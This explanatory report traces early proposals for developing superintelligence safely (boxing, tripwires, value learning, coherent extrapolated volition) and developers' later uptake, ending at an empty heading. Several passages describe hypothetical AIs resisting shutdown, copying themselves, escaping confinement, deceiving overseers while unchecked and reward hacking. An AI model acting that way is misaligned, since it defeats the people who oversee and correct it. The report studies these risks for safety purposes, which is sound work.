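# Proposals for developing superintelligence safely since the early 2010s, and what AI companies did with them

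## What did "safe superintelligence" mean in the early 2010s?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. In the early 2010s, many prominent scientists thought that even human-level AI was remote, but a few researchers argued that superintelligence would be dangerous and began to write down how people should develop it. They advised developers to confine the system, settle its goals first, avoid racing each other, and put safety research ahead of capability.

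Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones, which is a lower standard than superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field's proposals, contrasted AGI with the "narrow" AI of their day, which could match people at chess or arithmetic but not in general. They drew a sharp line between the two for simplicity, without assuming that one exists in reality. They also noted that most writers on superintelligence never said exactly what they meant by intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-described builder of "Friendly AI", was among those who tried, and he equated it with the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. For example, very few of the ways to arrange a heap of atoms make a working car, and an intelligent system can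 find one of them.

The idea of an intelligence explosion dates back to at least the 1960s. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts the statistician I. J. Good's argument that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at all such activities could design a better machine, which could then design a still better one. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

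Much of the early writing is about that proviso. The early writers wanted more than what is now called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. By "safe AGI" Sotala and Yampolskiy meant AGI that respects human values, or perhaps some idealised version of them. They kept the content of those values modest, noting that nearly everyone would agree that an AGI should not forcibly reprogram people's brains or destroy humanity. But they added that a solution had to make nearly all AGIs safe, or stop the rest from doing considerable harm. A company with a perfectly obedient model would meet the modern definition of alignment but could still fail this one, because its customers might be malicious or a competitor might be careless.

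### Who was writing

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's stated mission until 2006 was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI itself. It later turned to the dangers of advanced AI. Around the start of 2013 it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and that year it shifted its effort from public outreach to mathematics. One speaker in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* said part of the reason for the shift was that technical progress had to start "since no one else will".

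MIRI had only one full-time technical researcher at the beginning of 2014 and four by March 2015, according to its *2014 review* (2015). When Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, announced two of the new recruits, he invited the audience to mark the date: "March 2014, MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team."

The other centre was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director and did a good deal of work on the ethics of human enhancement, some of it to bring in funding. FHI came to focus on AI partly by accident. Bostrom started a book on existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction) in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller.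 FHI hired its technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

Some of the people who later built AI systems knew these groups well. Demis Hassabis, who had just founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, spoke at FHI's January 2011 conference, where attendees passed round an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. Legg had earlier won a $10,000 prize bearing the Singularity Institute's name.

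*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) estimates that MIRI and FHI did almost all AI safety work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. The estimate covers only organisations working explicitly on existential risk from superintelligence, so it leaves out mainstream computer scientists who worked on verifying and controlling software for other reasons. Muehlhauser had been talking to engineers who write the AI software for trains and planes and prove that, under certain conditions, the vehicles will not collide. None he had met expected fully autonomous systems to behave well by default, but almost none were thinking about the longer term.

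Individual AI researchers outside the two institutes, such as Steve Omohundro, Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard, also discussed the subject. It had critics too. A presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's professional society, reported overall scepticism about the risk from AGI, though it saw value in more research. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called worrying about that risk an "imprudent pastime" that distracted from nearer threats.

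Critics could point to the limits of AI systems at the time. Hardware was perhaps already sufficient. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite estimates of the brain's capacity between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 reached 10<sup>16</sup>, though by a measure that is not strictly comparable. But no software combined the brain's general ability to learn with the capacity to scale. Neural networks, which learn from examples, began advancing quickly in 2012, first in image recognition and then in Atari games, but researchers still trained a separate system for each kind of task.

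### The argument for danger

The argument has two steps, and neither supposes that the machine is malicious.

The first is what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A search for the best plan works the same way whatever the plan is for, so a system could be highly intelligent and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom thought such a system would be easier to build than one with human values.

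Bostrom argued that even a very intelligent mind might not discover what is morally right and act on it, because an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever further faculty lets one grasp moral facts. His argument is compatible with the existence of moral facts, and even with the view that a fully rational agent would be moved by them. It concerns what could exist, not how likely developers are to produce a system with a bad goal. Bostrom allowed for exceptions even to this claim about what is possible. A very simple system may have no room for complex motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay clever for long.

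The second step is that most goals give an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrated this with a chess-playing robot. If the robot chooses its actions by how much chess they lead to, it will act to prevent anyone from turning it off, even if nobody programmed in a survival instinct, because it can't play once it is off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, because these lead to more chess. The robot also has a reason to protect its goal from being changed, since a future version that no longer cared about chess would not play it.

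Bostrom generalised this as instrumental convergence. Survival, stable goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent with a limited goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, may keep using resources. After making the paperclips, it can become more confident that there are 32 by counting again, and then again with better instruments. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if using resources has no downside for it and no alternative scores higher.

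Together, these steps imply that a superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal might treat people as obstacles or raw material. They also imply that good conduct while a system is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. For example, an agent whose real aim is computing the digits of pi may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits, and turn on them when it no longer does.

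There was less agreement about how widely the second step applied than the talk of chess robots suggests. Omohundro expected almost every sufficiently powerful system to converge on the architecture of a rational economic agent maximising a utility function (a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is), because any other agent would leave itself open to exploitation. Bostrom was more careful. He argued that an agent loses little by being somewhat incoherent if it meets no one trying to exploit it, and that rivals of similar power complicate the case for limitless expansion. Burden raises a broader doubt, which is that humans are the most general intelligence anyone knows of and do not obviously maximise a utility function.

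### Three working assumptions

The two steps leave open how a superintelligence would arrive. On that, much of the early writing shared three assumptions.

One concern was that progress might become sudden. Writers distinguished a soft takeoff, in which AGI outgrows human abilities slowly enough for people to keep correcting it, from a hard takeoff, in which it gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy list three routes to a hard takeoff. Hardware might advance faster than software, so that the first working AGI program could immediately run in thousands of copies. Machines might design faster machines, or an AGI might improve its own intelligence, as Good had imagined.

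They also explain why a slow start need not be reassuring. Suppose human work is the bottleneck in AI development and the automated part takes no time. If *h* is the share of the work that still needs people, development speed is proportional to 1/*h*. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, but going from half to 99 per cent multiplies it by a further fifty. Someone who saw only the first half automated might easily conclude that automation makes little difference.

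Some people who planned for a hard takeoff were unsure it would happen. Yudkowsky argued that it was likely, but also that caution means preparing for the worst case, and a hard takeoff leaves the least time to fix mistakes. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that a soft takeoff is also dangerous because it leaves time for many competing AGIs to appear, and those least constrained by respect for human values might win.

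The next assumption was that a single small team might build superintelligence first, and that being first would be decisive. In Yudkowsky's default scenario, the first self-modifying AI to pass human level would potentially have something close to absolute physical power. Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage and shape the whole future according to its preferences. The Singularity Institute, a charity with a handful of staff, originally set out to build the decisive AI itself, which makes sense only if it thought a team that small could succeed.

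The third was that designers would deliberately specify the system's goals. Bostrom's first method for predicting what a superintelligence would do was to ask what its programmers wanted, assuming they could engineer a goal system that stably pursued it. Omohundro thought it critical to represent the utility function explicitly and safeguard it. On this view, the difficulty was writing the goal down correctly. A machine told to satisfy human preferences might alter people's brains to make them want whatever was easiest to supply. Yudkowsky argued that leaving out even one value could ruin the result. Without novelty, for example, an AGI might fill the solar system with minds repeating one excellent experience forever. Some researchers proposed having the AI learn human values instead, but they still expected to design it deliberately to do so.

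The argument for danger did not depend on this third assumption. Omohundro told his audience that he did not care whether a system consisted of neural networks or theorem provers, because the same pressures would act on any of them. The proposed remedies depended more on the type of system. MIRI's 2014 technical agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, the branch of AI that relies on large neural networks.

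Several writers expected something different from the start. The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky's sudden, local takeoff in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, which MIRI later published as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson expected AGI to bring fast growth, with the economy doubling in months instead of years, but he saw this as an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution more than a catastrophe. J. Storrs Hall held that a lone AGI would do better to specialise and trade than to work alone on improving itself, though a community of trading AGIs could still improve together and leave humans behind. Francis Heylighen expected superintelligence to emerge from networks of people and machines and thought a stand-alone computer very unlikely to achieve it. The physicist David Deutsch denied that superintelligent AGI was possible,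 arguing that human minds are already universal reasoners and that computers can at most speed up the testing of theories.

### AI in December 2026

The strongest public models now come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are not superintelligent, and whether they count as AGI depends on how wide a range of tasks the definition requires. AI also writes most of the code at the leading companies, so it already does part of the work of developing new models.

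### Four grades of uptake

Praising a proposal commits a company to very little, so this report sorts developers' responses to early advice into four grades of uptake rather than asking only whether they "followed" it.

- Endorsed in public: people with influence say that the proposal is right. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell signed an open letter in January 2015 on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI.
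- Written into policy: a developer or government puts the proposal into a document that is meant to guide its conduct. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates to 2023 the movement of AI companies towards responsible scaling policies, which link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.
- Carried out: someone actually does it. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and at first held back the full version.
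- Kept when costly: the developer goes on doing it after it has begun to cost money, time or position. A company would reach this grade if its own safety rule kept a finished model off the market while a rival sold one just as good.

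## What did the early proposals tell developers to do?

Most of the advice is in two works, a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The survey collects the whole field's proposals and judges each one briefly, while the book considers fewer proposals in more depth. The survey first appeared in 2013 as a MIRI technical report with more than 250 references, and the journal *Physica Scripta* published it in December 2014. Bostrom's book came out shortly before the journal version, too late for Sotala and Yampolskiy to take proper account of it.

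Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposals into three classes. Societal proposals are about what governments and the public should do, from ignoring the problem to banning the research. External constraints limit what an AGI can do, regardless of its goals. Internal constraints are design features that give an AGI goals that lead it to behave well, or at least make it easier to control. They thought seven proposals were the most promising, five for the medium term and two for the long term.

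### Buying time

The first medium-term proposal was regulation. Yampolskiy suggested review boards like those that oversee medical research at universities, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban. The judge Richard Posner wanted a US federal board that could forbid projects posing an undue risk to human survival. The most detailed plan was Grant Wilson's proposed treaty, under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research raised a "reasonable level of concern". If it did, states would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it.

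Sotala and Yampolskiy saw serious obstacles to international regulation. A single country's refusal could defeat a treaty, and an AGI project is easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. If one country held back, others might even hurry to gain an advantage. They still supported regulation, because many technologies are subject to international rules and an arms race seemed one of the worst possible outcomes. But they admitted they did not know what kind of regulation would work.

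The second proposal was merging with machines. Its most ambitious form is uploading, which means copying the information in a human brain into a computer and running the mind there. An uploaded research team could work much faster than everyone else and spend the extra time on safety. But AGI might well come first. Yudkowsky compared uploading to enlarging a living bird until it can carry passengers, which is much harder than learning the principles of flight and building a Boeing 747. AGIs would also probably overtake uploaded people eventually, because brains did not evolve to be easy to modify. Competition among minds that can copy themselves might erode human values too.

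Confinement, also called boxing, means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect outside its own computer. Yampolskiy proposed asking a confined AGI only "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without it. For example, a researcher could ask which of two possible cancer treatments to investigate first, and the answer would only speed up the research. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested mixing in test questions with known answers and setting up "honey pots", tempting resources left where the system was forbidden to go.

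The consensus in the field was that confinement might gain developers some time with less advanced systems but would be useless against a superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy still wanted someone to develop cheap, ready-made confinement software, because a team that reached AGI unexpectedly might have made no other preparations. But they worried that the software would lead careless teams to believe they had done enough.

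An oracle AI is a proposed system that only answers questions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that one could be safe if it was "just a calculator" with no goals of its own. But an oracle could still give bad advice, and one whose goal was to answer as many questions as possible might manipulate people into asking easy ones.

Sotala and Yampolskiy put more weight on the economic problem that owners would be tempted to let an oracle act. Trading software that waits for a person's approval loses to software that doesn't. The US military was already planning to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where they approve each action, to "on the loop", where they only supervise. People might also stop checking the oracle's advice. Doctors who come to trust a medical advice program may start following it automatically, so that it in effect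 makes the decisions.

The last medium-term proposal was to give an AGI motivational weaknesses, which make it easier to control without improving its values. Designers could make it care far more about the near future than the distant future, or give it goals that are easy to satisfy. For instance, it might get almost all the reward it could want just from a signal that people can cut off. It would then have little to gain by attacking them, even if it was sure to win. However, the system would have a reason to hide misbehaviour, and an arms race would tempt developers to remove the weakness.

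### Giving the system good values

None of this would stop someone else from building an unsafe AGI, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that people would eventually need AGIs that were safe even when free to act. They considered value learning the most reliable approach, if anyone could make it work. In value learning, an AI learns what people value instead of having designers write its goals by hand. In Daniel Dewey's version, designers give the system a range of utility functions that people might have, with a probability for each, and the system looks for those that fit best.

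However, human wants may not form a utility function, because they change over time and contradict each other. People also have desires about their desires, as when an addict wants a drug but wishes they didn't. The system would also have to behave safely while it was still learning.

The alternative was an AGI with a human-like architecture, close enough to the human mind to acquire morality as people do. This might be easier to build, since designers could copy mechanisms from the brain. But a small departure from the human mind might produce values that most people would reject, and even an exact copy would offer little reassurance, given how often humans abuse power. Less human-like designs might also be more efficient and outcompete it.

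Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected simply rewarding an AGI for good behaviour. They argued that the AGI might behave well in tests but differently elsewhere, and that it would be safe only while people could stop it from getting the reward by other means. Hibbard had proposed training AI to value human happiness, but withdrew the proposal because such a system might alter people to make them happy against their will.

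The early proposals also called for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has some property, such as keeping its original goals when it rewrites itself. They described this as the only way to be highly confident that a system was safe, but doubted that it was possible for something as vague as respect for human values. Even a proof might not guarantee safety, since attackers had broken working versions of many communication protocols that cryptographers had proved secure. Those proofs assumed things that were not true in practice.

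### Bostrom's eight methods of control

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided control methods into those that limit what a system can do and those that shape its goals. A summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies stresses his point that developers must have their methods in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be too powerful to constrain.

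The first of four ways to limit capability is boxing, which can be physical or informational. Removing a computer's robotic arms is not enough, since the system might send radio signals by moving electrons around in its circuits. A metal cage would block the signals, but Bostrom took the example as a warning about flaws that nobody has thought of yet. Even without an internet connection, the system might persuade or trick the people who talk to it into letting it out. Total isolation would make the system useless, and even that would fail once anyone examined it, because an AI that expected people to study its power use or memory could choose its behaviour to influence them.

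The second method is to give the system incentives to cooperate. Laws and social pressure restrain people and companies, but only while no one is strong enough to ignore them. Bostrom therefore considered rewarding the AI with secret codes that it is built to desire and cannot forge. The first code would give it 99 per cent of the maximum satisfaction it could ever have, the second would give it 99 per cent of the remainder, and so on. If rebelling carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next code, cooperating carries a risk below 1 per cent, and losing a code means getting nothing more, then cooperation is worth over 98.01 per cent of the maximum (0.99 × 0.99). Rebellion is worth at most 98 per cent, even if success would bring the AI everything it wants.

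The margin is tiny, and it depends on the AI trusting people to keep rewarding it. If it thinks they are likely to change their minds or become incapacitated, seizing the codes may look safer. The scheme also assumes people can tell whether the AI's work is in their interest.

Stunting, the third method, means restricting the system's mental abilities or its information. Developers would have to restrict the system enough to keep it from finding a way to make itself smarter, but not so much that it becomes ordinary software. Withholding information is also hard, because a superintelligence given only facts about peptide chemistry might work out a good deal about the scientists who collected them, including what instruments they used and what kind of society they live in.

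The fourth is tripwires, which are tests that run on the system, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down if they detect something dangerous. They can check its behaviour, its abilities or the contents of its mind.

Some readers thought Bostrom made control sound too hard. In *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who felt that Bostrom had not thought enough about simply pulling the plug, if necessary at the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called control an engineering problem and expected people to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. That is reasonable if the AI cannot resist or hide its aims, which Bostrom doubted. Grace herself worried that limiting one system, like slowing down AI research, mostly delays the problem, since somebody less careful may build an unconstrained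 one.

The other four methods concern motivation. Direct specification means writing down the rules or goals the system should follow, as in Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Bostrom thought a small mistake in them could be catastrophic. An AI told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with whatever computations met its definition of pleasure with the fewest resources, and if the definition was slightly wrong, nothing would feel any pleasure. In *Superintelligence 14*, Grace questioned whether the problem was so hopeless, since the familiar examples of failure came from a few people thinking briefly and no one had tried putting a thousand researchers on it for a decade.

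A more modest option, domesticity, is to give the system goals that keep its ambitions small. An oracle's goal could be to answer one question truthfully with limited computing power and then stop. Developers would still have to define "small impact" in a way that holds however the system's understanding of the world changes. Bostrom liked combining domesticity with boxing, so that the AI would lack both the ability and the motivation to escape.

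Indirect normativity leaves most of the philosophical work to the AI. Designers describe a process for finding the right goals, such as working out what people would want after long, careful thought, and the AI carries it out. Finally, augmentation starts with a mind that already has decent motives, such as a person's, and makes it more intelligent. This doesn't help anyone building an AI from scratch, and greater intelligence might corrupt those motives.

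Bostrom advised choosing a compatible set of the eight methods for each type of system, without naming one as the best. He wrote that even a weak method could be worth adding if it was easy to implement and did not interfere with the others.

### Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that developers build a friendly AI whose overarching goal is to benefit humans. It would derive all its other goals from that one. He said developers could fail technically, by writing code that does not work as they think it does, or philosophically, by building the wrong thing even though the code works perfectly.

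In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a form of indirect normativity, to avoid philosophical failure. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and would act on the wishes people would then share. One supporter's list of its attractions includes correcting desires based on factual mistakes. The list also includes the condition that only one superintelligence is built and that it takes control of the world.

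Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the general approach was important but its details were very uncertain. On one reading, the AI would have to model everyone on Earth and how their values would develop as they grew wiser and influenced each other. There may also be several reasonable ways to extrapolate people's wishes, with no objective basis for choosing one. Goertzel pointed out that removing contradictions from a set of beliefs can produce a set very different from the original, even when a closer consistent set exists. He added that the same might happen to human values.

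Yudkowsky was among those who argued that external constraints were unlikely to hold an AGI much more intelligent than humans. He also argued that even if a superintelligent oracle stayed confined, people would need to know that its goals were good before acting on its advice, because it might recommend a plan that no human can understand.

Bostrom's partial reply was that even an untrustworthy oracle is useful when its answers are hard to find but easy to check, as mathematical proofs are. When checking is possible but takes a lot of work, people could check a random sample. But a deceptive oracle could tell the truth whenever it expected a check to be possible and lie the rest of the time. Confinement can therefore make some uses of an untrusted system safer, but not those where people can't check its answers.

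### The common good principle

A superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly could still give them enormous power over everyone else. In response, Bostrom proposed the common good principle, which Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 28*. Under this principle, people should build superintelligence only to benefit everyone and to serve moral ideals that most people share.

Part of the case for sharing the gains with everyone is fairness, since a superintelligence project puts everyone at risk, including people who never agreed to it. Bostrom also appealed to self-interest. If the universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one unclaimed galaxy for every living person, and most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. He added that developers should commit early to sharing, while nobody knows who will win, because a clear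 leader has less reason to share.

Few people directly opposed the principle, perhaps because it required so few specific actions. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, called it worthy but not new, and complained that Bostrom's book offered few concrete suggestions for acting on the concerns it raised. For example, Bostrom favoured rival projects investing in each other, but did not explain how to get competing companies to do so.

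### The dissenters

Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued in 2012 for developing AGI as open-source software instead of regulating it. They thought regulation was unlikely because AGI had obvious economic benefits and nobody could say where narrow AI ended and AGI began. They also thought it might be safer to invest in AGI early, while primitive tools and hardware would keep progress gradual. Under their proposal, AGIs would discover human values by cooperating with people, instead of having a careful few settle those values in advance, and a community of AGIs would police its members. The main weakness is that this would fail in a hard takeoff, when an AGI could take control before anyone had taught it the right values.

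Goertzel also proposed an "AI nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would watch the world for dangers, including more advanced AI. It would command a large force of robots and a powerful surveillance network, and after a set period would hand control to a more intelligent successor. This was meant to allow time to design the successor well. But the nanny's goals would need to be precise enough for it to stop other AGIs without harming people, and specifying them may be no easier than specifying the goals of a superintelligence.

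Hanson thought the emphasis on values was a mistake. People can trust neighbours with different values because they share laws and institutions, and he wanted AGIs to live under the same kind of arrangement. In his view, humans might own only a small part of a much richer world, but they could keep it, just as younger workers do not seize the savings of the retired.

Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that trade does not protect those who have too little to offer. For example, Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924. Every horse could have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. Much smarter AGIs could also trick people into ruinous deals without violating their property rights. Enforcing the law would ultimately require AGIs that were already safe.

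Others advised doing nothing, at least for now. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource and should not be spent on unlikely futures. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, expected the dangers to be no worse than those of other technologies. A few writers held that human extinction would not matter if better machines took over. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that ignoring the risk completely requires confidence that AGI is very remote, that it would be harmless, that it is too early to work on the risk, or that it would be acceptable for AGI to destroy humanity. They noted that people study asteroid defence even though the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact in the next century is probably below 0.1 per cent, and they thought AGI within a century was much more likely.

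### Nine recommendations

These writers never agreed on a joint programme, and much of their advice was for governments. Applied to developers, their advice amounts to nine recommendations.

1. **Settle the system's goals first.** Yudkowsky and Bostrom held that developers must do this before a system becomes superintelligent. Hanson preferred to rely on law, Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGIs and people to work out values together, and Kelly expected to correct mistakes as they appeared.

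2. **Confine it.** Yampolskiy, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom all developed methods for this, mostly as one safeguard among several. Yudkowsky doubted that any box would hold a superintelligence.

3. **Control what is published.** Wilson's treaty included oversight of scientific publications. Bostrom suggested that scientists on an international superintelligence project might have to communicate with the outside world through a single vetted channel. Goertzel, Pitt and Hibbard favoured open source. Bostrom's own view was mixed, and in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* he judged the short-term effects of more openness mostly beneficial and the longer-term ones complex.

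4. **Avoid a race.** Bostrom warned that competitors would cut back on safety, and Sotala and Yampolskiy agreed. Brundage, in comments quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, thought Bostrom's model of a race probably too simple, since customers might reward safer companies and work on safety might also make AI more capable.

5. **Stop at danger signs.** This is the purpose of Bostrom's tripwires, and Wilson wanted states to be able to suspend dangerous research. Good had warned decades earlier that a superhuman machine might find ways to prevent a shutdown. Clegg thought that people could always cut the power.

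6. **Do not let capability outrun safety.** Bostrom called for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first. Muehlhauser argued for the same ordering in AI research. Goertzel and Pitt suggested limiting how fast an AGI improves itself, but saw a case for starting to build AGI early. A few writers went further and proposed abandoning AGI research or restricting computer hardware, which Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider viable.

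7. **Put safety research first.** Sotala and Yampolskiy sided with those who saw funding for this research as the primary solution. Legg, before co-founding DeepMind, had proposed an organisation that would back promising safe-AGI teams and cut off those that made no progress. Nordmann and Dennett thought that the subject distracted from more pressing problems.

8. **Submit to outside review.** Yampolskiy, Posner and Wilson each proposed a body with power over dangerous projects. The legal scholar John McGinnis thought that governments should fund safe AGI instead of regulating it, and Goertzel and Pitt preferred openness to regulation.

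9. **Share the benefits.** Bostrom's common good principle asks this of whoever succeeds. The roboticist Hans Moravec wanted governments to tax the robot economy to support people. Hanson put less weight on redistribution and more on making sure that AGIs respect what people already own.

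## How did the technical plan change when AI came to be trained rather than designed?

The advice to start by settling a system's goals assumed that people would design those goals. Developers now choose a training procedure, run it on an enormous amount of computing power and test the result. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed".

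### Theory first

MIRI published the most developed version of the older plan in December 2014. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote that developers would need to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specify beneficial goals formally, and get the agent to cooperate while its programmers fix their inevitable mistakes. They thought most of the problems people could already work on were about reliability.

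They argued that testing alone could never justify enough confidence in a superintelligence. In one experiment, an evolutionary search program was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. Instead, it turned tracks on the motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The program would never have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant, and a superintelligence might find much stranger ones.

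Soares and Fallenstein used the history of computer chess to explain what they wanted from theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No real computer can do that, but the description gives programmers an ideal to approximate in practical chess programs. Soares and Fallenstein thought general intelligence needed a similar foundation.

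Their open problems were abstract too. Suppose designers give an AI the goal of making as much diamond as possible, and define diamond by the arrangement of its atoms. If the AI comes to model the world with quantum physics, it needs a way to identify diamond in a description that no longer treats atoms as basic. Another problem was how an agent could trust a smarter successor that reasons the way it does, since the obvious argument ("my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is too") leads to contradictions in formal logic.

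They admitted that practice has often come before theory, but said theory had to come first where mistakes could kill people. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a post about the report, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. The reader thought that safety and capability "must co-evolve", and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Most of the field went on to work in roughly this way, developing safety and capability together.

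### Problems that researchers could test

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) said that people could discuss AI accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. The team, which included researchers from Google and OpenAI, illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

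The robot might knock over a vase to reach a mess faster. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. People can't check every object the robot throws away, so it has to learn from occasional checks that a stray phone is not rubbish. While experimenting, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

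The vase is a small version of Bostrom's problem of defining "small impact", which Amodei and colleagues also found hard. A robot that loses points for any change in its surroundings will try to stop people from changing things. Designers could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but it is dangerous for a robot to suddenly do nothing while carrying a heavy box. But researchers could now test solutions on the machine learning systems of the day. MIRI moved in this direction too, with a second agenda by Taylor et al. (2016) on eight research areas for advanced machine learning systems.

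### Learning from comparisons

A reward for scrambling an egg is hard to write down, but people can easily recognise a well-scrambled egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Shane Legg, used human judgments of behaviour to train agents in Atari games and simulated robot bodies.

Their method has three parts that run at the same time:

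1. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
2. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices. It scores each moment of a clip, and the clip with the higher total is the one it expects the person to prefer.
3. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error that strengthens whatever earns reward. The reward here is the reward model's prediction.

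If R(A) and R(B) are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the model's probability that a person will prefer A is

e<sup>R(A)</sup> / (e<sup>R(A)</sup> + e<sup>R(B)</sup>).

Equal totals give 50 per cent, a lead of one point for A gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three gives about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

People compare new clips of the agent's behaviour as it trains, so the reward model keeps improving. If the reward model were fixed, the agent could find and exploit its errors. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds on average, and most of the original tasks needed between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip,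 a task for which it was unclear how to write a suitable reward by hand.

Companies later applied the method to language models and had people compare written answers instead of clips. Pachocki calls the method key to training the early AI assistants.

### Was this value learning?

There is a good case that the 2017 method of training AI from human preferences continued earlier safety proposals. Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom's worry about a mismatch between human values and AI objectives, and said that communicating people's actual objectives to AI would be a significant step towards addressing it. Soares and Fallenstein had also expected an AI to learn values from training data, much as software learns to recognise cats without anyone writing a rule for what a cat looks like. The method even faintly resembles Dewey's proposal for a system that considers many possible utility functions,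 because it trains several reward models and asks people about the clips on which the models' predictions differ most, although choosing clips this way made the results worse on some tasks.

But Soares and Fallenstein wanted much more than a system that predicts people's choices. If training data labelled happy people "good" and suffering people "bad", the simplest rule that fits might count anything human-shaped that looks happy as good, and the AI might then build smiling mechanical dolls. They therefore wanted the system to notice ambiguities in its training data and ask people about them, and to model those people well enough to work out what they intend.

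A reward model learns to predict which answer people will choose, and people can all be fooled in the same way. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming people respond at random 10 per cent of the time. This assumption accounts for occasional slips but not for a convincing wrong answer that nearly everyone prefers. Sotala and Yampolskiy had favoured value learning but rejected simple training by reward.

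Developers carried out part of the value-learning proposal. They stopped trying to write every goal by hand and had AI systems learn from people instead, but without the safeguards that were supposed to make this learning reliable. They also changed the order, usually training a capable language model first and shaping its conduct afterwards. Human feedback made their products better, so their use of it does not show that they would keep a safety measure that put them at a commercial disadvantage.

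### Supervising work that people can't judge

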